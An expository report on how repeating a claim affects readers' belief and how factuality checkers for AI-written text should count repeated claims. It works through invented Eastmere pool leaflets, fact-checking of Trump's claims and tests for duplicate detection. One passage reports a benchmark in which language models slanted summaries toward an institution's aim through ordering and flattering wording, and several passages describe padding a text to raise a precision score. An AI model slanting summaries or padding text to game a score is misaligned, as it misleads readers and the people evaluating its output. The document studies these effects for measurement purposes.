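In studies of repeated persuasive messages, the effect most often rises with repetition and then falls, according to Koch's (2017) review, *Again and again (and again)*. In other studies, it levels off after the first exposure, which advertisers call wearout. The review covers attitudes, such as how much people like a product, and someone tired of an ad may dislike the product without doubting the ad's factual claims. The pattern is therefore only indirect evidence about belief in a factual claim.

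Two findings count against a simple rule that more than three repetitions backfire. Hassan and Barber found that belief didn't fall even for trivia statements people had seen 27 times. This is compatible with the persuasion explanation, because a fact about lithium doesn't seem like an attempt to persuade, but it means that a high count alone isn't enough to lower belief. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) also reports, from four preregistered experiments, that repetition makes a source more credible. If the same holds for a source with an obvious aim, the penalty in the formula would be smaller than Koch and Zerback's account suggests, or even become a gain.

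### How one voice can sound like many

Repetition can also change what readers believe about other people's opinions. In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (Weaver, Garcia and colleagues, 2007), participants read a few comments supposedly taken from a focus group or an email consultation, then estimated how widely the whole group shared the view. The comments fitted on a page, so these experiments are closer to reading a leaflet than most research on repetition is.

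In the first experiment, 177 students read about a fictitious proposal to preserve open space in New Jersey. Some read one comment in favour from a homeowner called Jim. Others read three comments that all made the same point about outdoor recreation in different words, either all from Jim or from three different homeowners. Later experiments compared one comment with three from the same person. The figures below are the participants' average estimates of the group's support:

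| Group and type of repetition | One comment | Three from one person |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey homeowners, reworded | 56.9% | 66.0% |
| New Jersey homeowners, reworded (new participants) | 60.4% | 67.3% |
| Invented Belgian party, identical copies | 38.3% | 44.2% |
| Invented Belgian party, reworded | 42.7% | 62.8% |
| US Republican Party, reworded | 43.0% | 39.3% |

For the unfamiliar groups, one person's repetition raised the estimate every time. In the experiment with identical copies, 271 of 305 people correctly reported that there was one speaker and that the comments were the same. The effect remained when Weaver and colleagues analysed only those people, so it did not arise simply because participants lost track of who was speaking.

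Weaver and colleagues say that one person repeating an opinion had, on average, 90% of the influence of three people expressing it. That figure compares final ratings, which were already fairly high after a single comment. In the New Jersey experiment, three homeowners raised the estimate of public support by 15.3 points over one comment. Jim repeating himself raised it by 9.1 points, or 59% as much, which is still a large effect for a speaker who adds no new supporters.

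The researchers attribute the effect to familiarity. In one experiment, participants read the comments and then identified words on a screen. Those who had read three comments recognised related words such as "tree" and "exercise" faster, relative to neutral words, than those who had read one. However, adjusting for this difference in speed reduced the link between repetition and estimated support only from 0.17 to 0.14, so familiarity, as measured here, explains a small part of the effect.

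Knowing the group's views protected readers from the effect of repetition at first. American students knew that a moderate position on abortion was unusual among Republicans, and repetition did not raise their estimates of how common it was. In another experiment, Princeton students read comments in favour of opening professional schools, such as a law school, which most people on campus opposed. Repetition made no significant difference when they answered straight away. After about five minutes reading an unrelated article, students who had read three comments from one student rated campus support at 4.37 out of 7, compared with 3.55 for those who had read one comment. Only one experiment supports this delayed effect.

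All these results come from one paper's studies of students, and they concern popularity, not truth. People often treat agreement as a sign of truth, so an author who seems to speak for many could gain credibility indirectly. But Weaver and colleagues also describe a 1981 study by Harkins and Petty in which three arguments for compulsory final exams from one student persuaded people no more than a single argument did.

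One of the experiments also shows a limit of counting claims. Participants read comments about whether the music company Napster should hire its next chief executive from outside. One employee made three comments in favor, each giving a different reason: outside candidates have experience of running a business, can help the company grow and bring a fresh perspective. Participants who read all three were more willing to recommend an outside hire than those who read one, with average ratings of 4.55 and 3.45 out of 7. A checker would extract three distinct claims and count each once, and its counts would not show that the employee had made the same recommendation three times.

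### Exact wording and paraphrase

A checker can easily record whether a claim is repeated verbatim or reworded, but the evidence doesn't establish which has more effect. *The Impact of Repetition-Induced Familiarity on Agreement With Weak and Strong Arguments* (Moons, Mackie and Garcia-Marques, 2009) cites a 1985 study by Begg and colleagues as evidence that verbatim repetition has the strongest effect on perceived truth. In Ye and colleagues' averages, the effect is larger for reworded statements, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

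Paraphrase also seems to have had a larger effect than identical copies in Weaver and colleagues' results for the invented Belgian party, raising estimated support by 20 points rather than 6. But the two figures come from different experiments, and the copies looked like a fault in the email software, so readers had a reason to ignore them. A fair comparison would randomly assign readers to a text with copies or one with paraphrases, and keep everything else the same.

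Begg and colleagues also found that repeating only part of a statement can make it seem truer. People rated a statement about the length of the Statue of Liberty's right arm as truer if they had previously seen just the words "Statue of Liberty". If leaflets work the same way, Text B's ten extra mentions of water in the pool could make its false claim about the pool's profit slightly more believable, even though Text B makes that claim only once. Counting how often each claim appears would not capture such an effect.

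### Close and spaced repetition

A checker can also measure how far apart the instances are. Readers will easily notice six mentions in consecutive sentences but may miss the repetition when the six are spread over a long report. Koch considers this interval important and criticises earlier theories for relying on the number of repetitions alone. His example is a product that appears in a film either several times within a minute or at intervals throughout.

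The best test is a 2013 experiment by Fernandes, described by Ernst and colleagues, that used negative campaign advertisements in a television programme. When the advertisements ran close together in one commercial break, viewers thought better of the candidate who sponsored them after three showings than after one, but their opinion fell again after five. When the advertisements ran in three separate breaks, viewers' opinion of the sponsoring candidate rose with every repetition, and their opinion of the attacked candidate fell.

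This is only one experiment, and it was about candidates rather than the truth of a claim. In Fazio and colleagues' text-message experiment, even the closely spaced messages arrived on different days. Neither experiment shows what gap between repetitions would matter in a document that takes a few minutes to read.

### Weak and strong arguments

Repetition may help a poor argument only when readers don't think much about it. Moons and colleagues tested this with 39 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who read arguments for introducing comprehensive exams. Some believed their own university was considering the exams, and others believed a distant one was. Each person read either weak or strong arguments, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with four arguments they had just seen once and four new ones.

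When the exams would affect someone else, repetition raised average agreement from 3.78 to 4.57, by a similar amount for weak and strong arguments. When the exams would affect the participants, repetition raised agreement with strong arguments from 4.32 to 5.17 but barely changed agreement with weak ones, which averaged 3.34 for new arguments and 3.20 for repeated ones. These averages are imprecise because each group had about ten people, but Moons and colleagues report that repetition also made weak arguments more persuasive to inattentive readers in two further experiments.

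Other studies repeated a whole message instead of separate arguments. Garcia-Marques and Mackie (2001), in *The Feeling of Familiarity as a Regulator of Persuasive Processing*, found that people who were already familiar with a message stopped responding differently to strong and weak arguments. But Cacioppo and Petty (1989) had found that repetition made people examine a message more closely and agree less with weak arguments. An experiment by Claypool, Mackie and colleagues (2004), in *The effects of personal relevance and repetition on persuasive processing*, may reconcile these findings. Repetition led people to examine a message more closely if the topic affected them and less closely if it did not.

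An Eastmere resident who swims every week might therefore scrutinise the leaflet's repeated claims, while someone from another town might accept them with less thought. Checking a text doesn't reveal who will read it. A checker's verdicts also don't measure argument strength, because in these studies a weak argument is one that people find unconvincing when they think about it. "The pool makes a profit" is false, but a reader who doesn't know the accounts could reasonably consider it a strong argument against closure.

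### What a count of six can support

None of these experiments used text written by a language model. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies how often an AI-written persuasive text repeats a claim while keeping the rest of the text the same. Jiang and colleagues measured how checkers scored their padded biographies, not what people believed after reading them. It is also unknown whether readers notice repetition more quickly, or are more suspicious of it, when they know that a machine wrote the text.

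If a checker correctly finds six instances of the profit claim in Text C, we can infer that the author gave it much more prominence than the other nine claims, which each appear once. If a resident knows little about the pool's finances and reads the leaflet without much attention, the extra mentions are more likely to raise belief in the claim than to lower it. This prediction about belief relies on experiments that used other kinds of material.

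The number of repetitions alone isn't enough to work out the size of the effect. In the text-message experiment, the final survey counted as one view, so by that count a resident would see the profit claim twice with Text A and seven times with Text C. At 0.25 points per doubling, the difference would be about 0.45 points on a six-point scale. In the poster experiment, which used a seven-point scale, the claim seen six times scored 1.02 points higher than the claim seen once when the slogan was neutral, but 0.08 points lower when it was negative.

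A checker also cannot infer from the count that the author meant to deceive anyone. The writer of Text C may believe that the pool makes a profit, and ordinary documents repeat their main point in the title, the summary and the conclusion. Six instances in one leaflet also come from one author, so they do not show how many people in Eastmere agree.

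## What the deduplicated score hides and how to report it

Texts A, B and C all have a deduplicated precision of 80%, so a resident who looks up the score for Text C can't tell that its author made the same false claim about the pool's profit six times.

### What disappears from Text C

Text C has 15 claim instances. Six of them, or 40%, are the false profit claim, and one is the false claim about the nearest other pool, so 47% of the instances are false. After the checker removes duplicates, two of the ten remaining claims are false, or 20%. The score rises from 53% to 80%, although the leaflet's text is unchanged.

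The author could repeat the profit claim any number of times without changing the deduplicated score. If the claim appeared 100 times, raw precision would be 8/109, or 7%, but deduplicated precision would still be 80%.

A short formula shows exactly what separates the two scores. Let *m* be the average number of instances per supported claim and *u* the average number per unsupported claim. Then

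**supported instances ÷ unsupported instances = (supported distinct claims ÷ unsupported distinct claims) × (m ÷ u)**

Text C states each supported claim once and each unsupported claim 3.5 times on average, so counting repeats lowers its ratio of supported to unsupported claims from 8/2 to 8/7. Text B states each supported claim 2.25 times on average and each unsupported claim once, so counting repeats raises its ratio from 8/2 to 18/2. Removing duplicates therefore raises a text's score if it repeats its unsupported claims more than its supported ones, and lowers the score if it does the opposite.

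A builder could publish both scores. A large gap between them reveals an imbalance but doesn't identify the repeated claim. Scores of 53% and 80% would also fit a leaflet that stated the profit claim four times and the claim about the nearest pool three times. If a leaflet stated all ten claims six times each, both scores would be 80% and the repetition wouldn't show.

The arithmetic is certain, but the harm to readers is an inference from psychology. Nobody appears to have tested whether people who see Text C with a score of 80% end up more misinformed than people who see Text A with the same score.

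### Whether repetition belongs in the score

There is a good case for leaving repetition out of the score, because precision measures a text's accuracy and repeating a false claim doesn't make it more false. Persuasiveness is a separate quantity that depends on the reader. In *All the President's Lies*, more repetitions of a falsehood were associated with more belief among Republicans and less among Democrats, so no single deduction for repetition would suit both groups.

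A combined score would also be hard to act on. If a model's score fell from 80% to 70%, its developer wouldn't know whether the model had made a new error or repeated an old one, and the two problems may need different fixes. Counting every instance would also reward padding again.

These reasons justify keeping repetition out of the precision score, but not deleting the counts. An editor deciding whether to print Text C would probably want to know that one of its two errors is also its main message. The checker already has the counts before it removes duplicates, so keeping them takes little extra work, and nobody can reconstruct them from the final percentage.

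Researchers may also need the counts later to answer questions the checker's builder never considered. The study of Trump's claims could relate belief to repetition only because *Washington Post* journalists had recorded each time he repeated a claim, instead of logging each falsehood once.

### Putting a repetition table beside the score

A repetition table lists the distinct claims in a text, with each one's verdict and number of instances. For the three leaflets, it looks like this:

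| Distinct claim | Verdict | Text A | Text B | Text C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pool contains water | Supported | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| The pool makes a profit | Unsupported | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| The nearest other public pool is 40 miles away | Unsupported | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each of the other seven claims | Supported | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All instances | | 10 | 20 | 15 |

Readers who care only about accuracy can count the claims in the table and ignore the numbers beside them, which gives 80% for every leaflet. The numbers are there for readers who care about prominence, who can see from them that Text B emphasizes water and Text C emphasizes profit. Either group can also use the table to recalculate raw precision.

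To produce the table, a checker has to label duplicates instead of deleting them. The extractor gives every claim instance an identifier and records which sentence it came from. The duplicate-finding step then assigns each instance to a distinct claim. The checker verifies each distinct claim once and applies the verdict to every instance of that claim, so Text B needs 10 checks instead of 20. As a safeguard, the program can confirm that the counts add up to the number of instances extracted.

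Some existing tools don't provide what this requires. Core returns only the claims it keeps, so a builder would need to add a step that matches each dropped claim to the one it repeats. An extractor that reads the whole text in one pass may list a repeated claim only once, which loses the count before deduplication. The builder could instruct it to return every occurrence, or search the text afterwards for sentences that state each claim.

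Suppose a leaflet makes two related claims, first that the pool makes a profit and later that it made a profit of £40,000 last year. Merging them in a table would lose the amount, which could be wrong even if the pool did make a profit, but treating them as unrelated would understate how often readers encounter the idea that the pool is profitable. Listing them as separate rows under one heading avoids both problems.

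### Reducing the table to one number

Someone who checks thousands of answers can't read a table for each one and will want a number to sort the answers by. The simplest candidates are the number of false instances, which is seven for Text C, and the highest count for any one false claim, which is six.

A more elaborate option gives each claim a weight that grows with its number of instances, but more and more slowly. Suppose a claim with *k* instances has the weight

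**weight = 1 + ln(k)**

A claim stated once then has a weight of 1, a claim stated six times 2.79, and a claim stated eleven times 3.40. Each repetition adds less weight than the one before, which loosely follows the experiments in which each further exposure to a statement added less belief. The weight is an illustration made for the Eastmere leaflets, and nobody has validated it as a measure of what readers believe.

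| Measure | Text A | Text B | Text C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduplicated precision | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False instances | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| False share of instances | 20% | 10% | 47% |
| Highest count for a false claim | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| False share of total weight | 20% | 16% | 32% |
| Total weight of false claims | 2 | 2 | 3.79 |

The false share of the weight correctly ranks Text C last, but it also makes Text B look better than Text A. The extra mentions of water raise the total weight from 10 to 12.40, while the false claims stay at 2. The logarithm reduces the reward for padding but doesn't remove it. If the author of Text C added ten mentions of water, the false share would fall from 32% to 27%.

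Adding true claims to a text can't lower the total weight of its false claims, because the total counts only false ones. Text B has the same total as Text A, and Text C stays at 3.79 no matter how many true claims about water its author adds. The total also doesn't penalise a writer for restating a true claim in a summary.

The total's weakness is that it grows with the length of the text. A report with 100 distinct claims, five of them false and each stated once, has a total of 5. That is worse than Text C's 3.79, although 95% of the report's claims are true. Dividing the total by the number of words would correct for length, but padding would again lower the result. The total is therefore safest for comparing texts of similar length, such as several answers to the same prompt.

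The total also depends on the choice of formula. Base-2 logarithms would be just as defensible, and they would make Text C's total 4.58 instead of 3.79. Mistakes in finding duplicates change the total too. If the checker wrongly sorted the six profit statements into two claims with three instances each, the total would rise from 3.79 to 5.20, although the number of false instances would still be seven. The total rises because each claim starts with a weight of 1.

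For now, the plain counts are the better choice. Anyone can check them against the text, and using them doesn't require guessing how readers think. A builder who wants a weighted number should publish the formula and report the counts beside it.

### How journalists count repeated falsehoods

Journalists covering Donald Trump's first presidency had to choose between these ways of counting. The *Washington Post* counted claim instances, in the terms used for the leaflets. The total it reported in Kessler, Rizzo and Kelly (2021), *Trump's false or misleading claims total 30,573 over 4 years*, included many repeated claims, as Poynter (2024) notes.

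Over three days of campaigning in October 2020, Trump gave a speech to older voters in Florida and held five rallies. CNN (2020) counted at least 66 separate false or misleading claims from those days, excluding repeats. About two weeks later, the *Post* counted 503 on the day before the election alone. The gap shows why a published count needs to state its counting rule, but it can't be used to measure how much of the *Post*'s number was repetition, because the two figures cover different days and come from different teams.

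The *Post*'s running total is ambiguous in the same way as the raw scores of Texts B and C. The *Post* counted an average of about six claims a day in Trump's first year as president and 39 a day in his last. He could have made more kinds of false claim, repeated the same ones more often, or just spoken more in public. The total alone can't separate these explanations, but the database behind it helps, because readers can search it by date, subject and venue and download the entries.

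The total also has no denominator. The *Post* logged only false and misleading claims, so nobody can use the database to calculate what share of Trump's statements were accurate. A repetition table for a single text is easier to complete because the checker also extracts the supported claims.

In December 2018 the *Post* added a category for the most repeated falsehoods, the Bottomless Pinocchio. A claim qualified if it had earned three or four Pinocchios, four being the worst ordinary rating, and had been repeated at least 20 times, according to the announcement quoted in Nieman Lab's *What We’re Reading*. Mediaite's *Joe Biden Earns 'Bottomless Pinocchio' from Washington Post Over Debunked Claims* reports that 56 of Trump's claims had qualified by the end of his term and that Biden received one just before the 2022 midterm elections.

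At 20 repetitions each, those 56 claims account for at least 1,120 statements, or nearly 4% of the 30,573. The true share is higher if any of them were repeated well over 20 times. By April 2019 the *Post* had already logged 160 instances of the claim that the government would have over 400 miles of border wall built by the end of 2020.

The category requires a claim to be both seriously false and often repeated, and it is worth copying how this separates two things that a single score would blend. The *Post*'s reason for requiring 20 repetitions is harder to transfer. It argued that after so many repetitions, the politician must know that the facts are wrong. This is plausible for a politician, because months may pass between statements, and fact-checkers and opponents have time to object. Poynter (2019) observes that politicians often correct themselves or drop a claim after a fact-check.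 The author of a leaflet, or a language model writing one answer, gets no such correction between the first mention and the sixth.

A checker that used a threshold would therefore flag claims for being prominent, without evidence about what the author knew. The threshold would also have to be much lower than 20, and no experiment shows what it should be. A table that gives the count avoids treating a claim with 19 instances differently from one with 20.

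Three journalists did the counting by hand, taking turns to go through Trump's tweets, speeches and media appearances, often at weekends. By spring 2019, Kessler estimated that the project had taken 118 extra eight-hour days. Poynter's 2024 article reports that he called it "exhausting" and that the *Post* later limited such counts to a president's first 100 days. Kessler left the newspaper in July 2025, and Indicator's *The Washington Post’s Fact Checker leaves newspaper with future of column uncertain* reported that the *Post* had not named a replacement. Software can count much faster, though it will group some claims wrongly.

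### Repetition as a propaganda label

Researchers who study propaganda treat repetition as a distinct technique. The dataset for SemEval-2020 Task 11, a public competition in detecting propaganda techniques in news articles, has a label for passages that repeat a message so that readers will eventually accept it.

An annotator applying this label marks a passage without deciding whether the message is true or counting how often it appears in the article, so a repeated true message and a repeated false one can get the same label. The label also implies a purpose, whereas the count in a repetition table doesn't show why the author repeated the claim.

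Software needs the rest of the article to label repeated claims well. For example, "The pool takes in more money than it spends" looks like an ordinary sentence on its own, and only the other profit claims show that it is a repetition.

### Good reasons to repeat a claim

Much repetition is harmless or useful. A council report might state the pool's annual loss in its title, summary, body and conclusion, so one true claim appears four times. A swimming teacher's handout might repeat a safety rule on every page so that children remember it. Neither writer is trying to raise a score or make a false claim more convincing.

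A repetition table doesn't penalize these cases, since it lists the repeated claim as supported. It also helps to record where each instance appears, because the report's four mentions fit an ordinary document structure, while four in one paragraph are harder to explain that way. A false claim is still an error wherever it appears, and one in a title and summary may reach more people than the same error in the middle of a long report.

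Corrections are harder, because they usually have to mention the claim they correct. Suppose the council replies to the leaflet:

> Campaigners say that Eastmere Pool makes a profit. It does not. The pool loses money every year.

A careless extractor might shorten the first sentence to "Eastmere Pool makes a profit". The checker would mark that claim as unsupported and count the campaigners' error against the council. If the extractor keeps the words "Campaigners say", the claim is true and the checker counts no false instance, even though residents have read the profit claim again.

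The table can deal with both points if it records whether the text asserts each instance of a claim, attributes it to someone else or denies it. Only assertions should count towards the author's precision, while attributed and denied claims can have their own column. Attributing a false claim to someone doesn't in itself correct it. An analysis by the campaign group Media Matters for America, mentioned in Poynter's 2019 article, found that major news outlets failed to debunk Trump's falsehoods about 65% of the time in their tweets.

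It is unclear how often a correction can safely repeat the error. The linguist George Lakoff advises journalists to begin with the truth, mention the falsehood briefly and then return to the truth, a format known as the truth sandwich. Experiments have not found it more effective than other kinds of correction, although either worked better than no correction.

Some evidence suggests that familiarity with a falsehood can also help people remember its correction. An abstract in the US National Science Foundation's public repository describes two experiments in which younger and older adults read false headlines once or three times before seeing corrections. Repetition made people better at spotting and remembering the corrections. But when people noticed a correction and later forgot it, they made more memory errors if they had read the headline three times. A checker that treated every mention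 of a myth as harmful would therefore misjudge some corrections.

### Repeated true claims that mislead

A text can also mislead without containing false claims. A leaflet from residents who want the pool to close might state six times, in different words, that the pool loses money every year, and mention once that four local schools hold lessons there. Both claims are true, so raw and deduplicated precision are both 100%, even though the leaflet gives the loss far more space than the lessons.

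*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this kind of distortion in text written by language models. Each of its 160 scenarios supplies six facts about a decision, three in favour and three against, and no fact repeats another. A model writes a neutral summary of the facts, then another for an institution with an aim, such as persuading people to invest. The facts stay the same, so differences between the summaries show what the aim changed.

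One of their five measures, emphasis, comes close to what a repetition table records:

**emphasis = (text about favourable facts − text about adverse facts) ÷ (text about either)**

The amount of text is the number of tokens, the short pieces of words that language models process. An emphasis of 0 means an even split, and 1 means that all of the text covers favourable facts. If the imagined leaflet's sentences are equally long, and "favourable" means favourable to closing the pool, its emphasis is (6 − 1) ÷ 7, or 0.71. If the leaflet stated each claim once, its emphasis would be 0.

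Giannouris and colleagues tested 12 model configurations and found much smaller shifts than that. Emphasis shifted most for Llama 3.1 8B, by 0.15 towards the institution's aim. It shifted by 0.01 in the same direction for GPT-5.4 and slightly the other way for one version of DeepSeek v4. A shift of 0.15 from an even split would raise the favourable facts' share of the text from 50% to about 57%.

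These figures are weak evidence about repetition itself, because a model can raise its emphasis score with one long sentence as easily as with several short ones. The instructions were also to write concise summaries, which leave little room to repeat a claim many times.

The more consistent changes were in order and wording. Models tended to put favourable facts earlier and describe them in more flattering terms, or to soften the adverse ones. In one example, a maximum cost of $8,900 becomes "just $8,900". The models rarely left facts out, so a recall measure would also have missed most of these changes. A repetition table wouldn't have caught them either, unless it also recorded each claim's wording and where it first appears.

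The table should list supported claims as well as errors. A report that listed only errors would be blank for the imagined closure leaflet, and the leaflet's author could present that blank report as proof of balance.

### A sample report for Text C

Suppose Text C has 15 sentences, one for each claim instance. A report on it could begin with a statement that any resident can understand:

> The council's records support eight of this leaflet's ten claims and contradict the other two. The leaflet states one of those two, that the pool makes a profit, six times.

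The figures would follow, with enough detail for someone else to repeat the calculation:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Evidence | The council's published records |
| Deduplicated precision | 8 of 10 distinct claims (80%) |
| Raw precision | 8 of 15 claim instances (53%) |
| False instances | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Most repeated false claim | "The pool makes a profit" (6 instances) |
| Rule for grouping claims | Two statements count as one claim if each entails the other |
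| Check on the grouping | One person read all 15 instances |

The repetition table comes last, with unsupported claims at the top. The leaflet's author asserts every claim directly, so this table needs no column for attributed or denied ones:

| Distinct claim | Verdict | Instances | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pool makes a profit | Unsupported (it loses money every year) | 6 | 3, 5, 8, 10, 12, 15 |
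| The nearest other public pool is 40 miles away | Unsupported (it is nine miles away) | 1 | 13 |
| The pool contains water | Supported | 1 | 1 |
| The pool opened in 1974 | Supported | 1 | 2 |
| The pool is 25 metres long | Supported | 1 | 4 |
| The council owns the pool | Supported | 1 | 6 |
| The pool opens seven days a week | Supported | 1 | 7 |
| Four local schools hold swimming lessons at the pool | Supported | 1 | 9 |
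| The council replaced the boiler in 2021 | Supported | 1 | 11 |
| The council will vote on closure in March | Supported | 1 | 14 |

The sentence numbers let a sceptical reader find all six profit statements and decide whether they make the same claim. They also show that the statements are spread through most of the leaflet and that one of them is its last sentence.

The report contains no prediction of how many residents will believe the profit claim and no accusation that the author lied. It also leaves out the weighted total of 3.79, because a resident couldn't tell whether that is high.

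A text with 100 distinct claims would need a shorter front page. The builder could limit it to unsupported claims and claims the text states three times or more. The complete table should go in an attached file, because the cut-off of three is a layout choice with no research behind it.

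## How to test a checker's handling of repetition

Text C is a short leaflet, so its sample report could say that one person had read all 15 instances. Nobody can read every instance in thousands of answers, so a builder has to find out beforehand how reliably the checker groups claims. The simplest way is to run it on texts whose correct counts the builder already knows.

### Tests with known answers

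Text A is a good starting point because the council's records settle all ten of its claims. The builder adds sentences to it and compares the checker's output with these results:

| Addition to Text A | Correct deduplicated precision | Correct change to the repetition table |
|---|---|---|
| Ten more statements that the pool contains water (true) | 8/10 = 80% | The water claim goes from 1 instance to 11 |
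| Five more statements that the pool makes a profit (false) | 8/10 = 80% | The profit claim goes from 1 instance to 6 |
| "The pool opened in 1975" (false) | 8/11 = 73% | One new row |
| "Eastmere Swimming Club owns the pool" (false) | 8/11 = 73% | One new row |
| "The pool does not make a profit" (true) | 9/11 = 82% | One new row |

The checker fails the first test if the score rises, because writers could still gain by padding. It passes the second test only if the score stays at 80% and the table shows all six instances. A checker that deletes duplicates without recording them would keep the score at 80% but would not show all six instances.

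The last three additions are near-duplicates, which resemble an existing claim but differ in a date, a name or a negation. If the checker merges 1975 with 1974, the score will be 80% or 70%, depending on which date it keeps. If it merges the two profit claims, the score will be 80% or 90%.

The builder should run the first two tests with three kinds of wording:

- **Exact copies:** "The pool makes a profit."
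- **Close paraphrases:** "The pool runs at a profit."
- **Looser restatements:** "The town's swimming baths take in more money than they spend."

Even exact copies of a claim can escape deduplication, because the extractor may add different context to each one. *DnDScore* (2024) used Core to filter claims from several extraction methods. The method that added context before splitting the text had the most claims left after filtering, partly because the wording of the added context varied slightly and Core didn't remove all the duplicates. The tests should therefore start from the full text instead of a ready-made list of claims.

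A checker could group two paraphrases correctly but still give a wrong score, because its verdict may depend on which one it verifies. Ramprasad and Wallace found that two trained metrics, MiniCheck and UniEval, often gave lower scores to sentences reworded with a negation that left the meaning unchanged. Running each test again with verdicts supplied by a person separates grouping errors from verdict errors. The builder should also run the unchanged text several times, since language models can give different outputs for the same input.

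Comparing a checker's scores with existing human scores is a poor substitute for these tests. *TriQua* (2026) compares its factuality scores, with and without merging repeated units, against human-annotated scores for 157 ChatGPT-written biographies. But the human-annotated score is the share of all extracted facts that are supported. By that definition, Text B's correct score would be 90%, so a checker that removed the copies would seem less accurate.

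The builder also needs a written rule for what counts as the same claim. The prompt in *CLIPPER* (2025), a method for generating training data, treats two facts as duplicates if they contain the same information in different words, and requires an explanation for each match. In *DailyReport*, the ban on merging claims with different details can conflict with the rule that a claim should be merged into one that completely covers its core fact. Both rules apply to "The pool makes a profit" and "The pool made a profit of £40,000 last year". *DailyReport* also keeps both copies of a fact that appears once in the body of a document and once in a table, whereas a repetition table should count them as two instances of one claim. Two people should label the test pairs independently, and their disagreements will show where the rule needs work.

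### Choosing near-duplicates that expose mistakes

Near-duplicates are especially hard for checkers that compare embeddings. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), inserting "not" into a long sentence about grant funding left a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original, while a non-negated version that differed by two words had a similarity of 0.96. A threshold of 0.97 would merge the contradiction with the original and keep the harmless variant separate.

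Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested several tools that make decisions based on the similarity between texts. One was a filter in LangChain, a software toolkit for building applications with language models. The filter treats documents as redundant when their similarity reaches 0.95. On Frias's test pairs, it dropped the disagreeing document between 20% and 90% of the time. None of the test suites for the four software components Frias examined included a pair of texts with mostly the same wording but different meanings.

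He also found that carelessly written test pairs can give misleading results. People usually reverse a sentence's meaning by changing a word or two, but they paraphrase it by replacing most of the words. In his material, natural reversals shared about 72% of their words with the original, and full paraphrases about 6%. A test set with this pattern can't show whether a method responds to meaning or just to wording.

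To separate the two, Frias crossed them. For the claim "Eastmere Pool makes a profit", his design would need four kinds of pair:

| | Mostly the same words | Mostly different words |
|---|---|---|
| **Same meaning** | "Eastmere Pool turns a profit." | "The town's swimming baths take in more money than they spend." |
| **Opposite meaning** | "Eastmere Pool makes no profit." | "The town's swimming baths cost more to run than they earn." |

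Frias measured how often a pair with the same meaning had a higher similarity than a pair with opposite meanings, where guessing would give 50%. With the natural test pairs, the rate was 0% in 13 of 18 comparisons. With the crossed design, it ranged from 44% to 82%, depending on the embedding model and the task. Some embeddings therefore carry useful information about meaning that did not show up with the natural pairs.

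Frias also tested a tool meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed, and it missed all 56 changes. Its similarity scores were more useful for detecting negation than for detecting changes in quantity or weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should", where they were least useful. To test for changes like these, a builder could add "The pool is 50 metres long" and "The council may vote on closure in March" to the Eastmere tests.

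Different people should write the examples for tuning the checker and those for the final test. Frias tuned one of his attempted repairs on the crossed pairs. It reached a balanced accuracy of 75% on one of his own test sets but 53% on a set from a separate writing session, where guessing would give 50%. An NLI model did little better than chance on that second set. Filters such as Core may have the same weakness, though Frias tested the model on rewritten instructions, not on extracted claims. His study had one author and only ten pairs of each kind per task, so the percentages are rough.

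### Precision and recall for duplicate detection

The score tests show whether the final percentage is right, but two grouping mistakes can cancel out. Comparing the groups themselves catches this. Take six statements from a short leaflet:

1. The pool makes a profit. (false)
2. The pool takes in more money than it spends. (false)
3. The pool earns more than it costs. (false)
4. The pool opened in 1974. (true)
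5. The pool opened in 1975. (false)
6. The pool dates from 1974. (true)

The correct groups are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 6} and {5}. They contain four duplicate pairs: 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 and 4–6. Two measures then describe a checker's grouping:

- **Pair precision** = correctly merged pairs ÷ all merged pairs
- **Pair recall** = correctly merged pairs ÷ all true duplicate pairs

| Checker's groups | Pair precision | Pair recall | Deduplicated precision |
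|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3}, {4, 6}, {5} (correct) | 4/4 = 100% | 4/4 = 100% | 1/3 = 33% |
| {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} (wrong merge) | 4/6 = 67% | 4/4 = 100% | 1/2 = 50%, or 0% if it keeps 1975 |
| {1, 2}, {3}, {4, 6}, {5} (missed duplicate) | 2/2 = 100% | 2/4 = 50% | 1/4 = 25% |
| {1, 2}, {3}, {4, 5, 6} (both mistakes) | 2/4 = 50% | 2/4 = 50% | 1/3 = 33%, or 0% if it keeps 1975 |

The wrong merge raises the score from 33% to 50% by hiding the false date. In the last row, the checker makes both mistakes and can still report the correct 33%.

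Large groups dominate these measures because a claim with *k* instances has *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs. The eleven statements about water in Text B make 55 pairs, and the six profit statements in Text C make 15. A checker that grouped all the water statements and none of the profit statements would have a pair recall of 55/70, or 79%, even though it missed every repetition of the false claim. Reporting results separately for each kind of test avoids this problem and also shows whether dates, names or negations cause the errors.

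A perfect result on a small test set is weak evidence. If a checker makes no wrong merges in 30 near-duplicate pairs, its true error rate on such pairs could still be nearly 10%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 pairs with no wrong merges.

### An experiment with readers

A checker that passes every test counts repetitions correctly, but its counts may not predict what readers believe. Finding out whether they do requires an experiment that changes only the number of repetitions.

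Researchers could write four versions of a leaflet about a real but little-known swimming pool, stating one claim about its finances once, twice, four times or eight times, in different words each time. The versions with fewer repetitions would include other sentences about the pool to keep the length constant. Every version would then mention the pool equally often, which matters because seeing part of a statement can also make the whole seem truer. A fifth version without the claim would show how much the first mention adds.

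Half the readers would see a true version of the claim and half a false one. With several pools, some profitable and some not, "makes a profit" and "loses money" could each be true half the time, so the difference in wording wouldn't affect the comparison. Researchers would randomly assign readers to versions and tell them the facts afterwards.

One group of readers would rate the claim's truth straight away, and another group would rate it a week later. The same people shouldn't do both, because judging a claim's truth when they first see it nearly removes the effect of repetition.

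Readers would also rate how much they like the statement, half of them before rating its truth. People tend to like things more just because they have seen them before, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. If eight mentions raise the truth and liking ratings by similar amounts, readers may have become more favourable to the statement in general, and the truth rating alone would exaggerate the change in belief. If only the truth rating rises, the effect is specific to belief.

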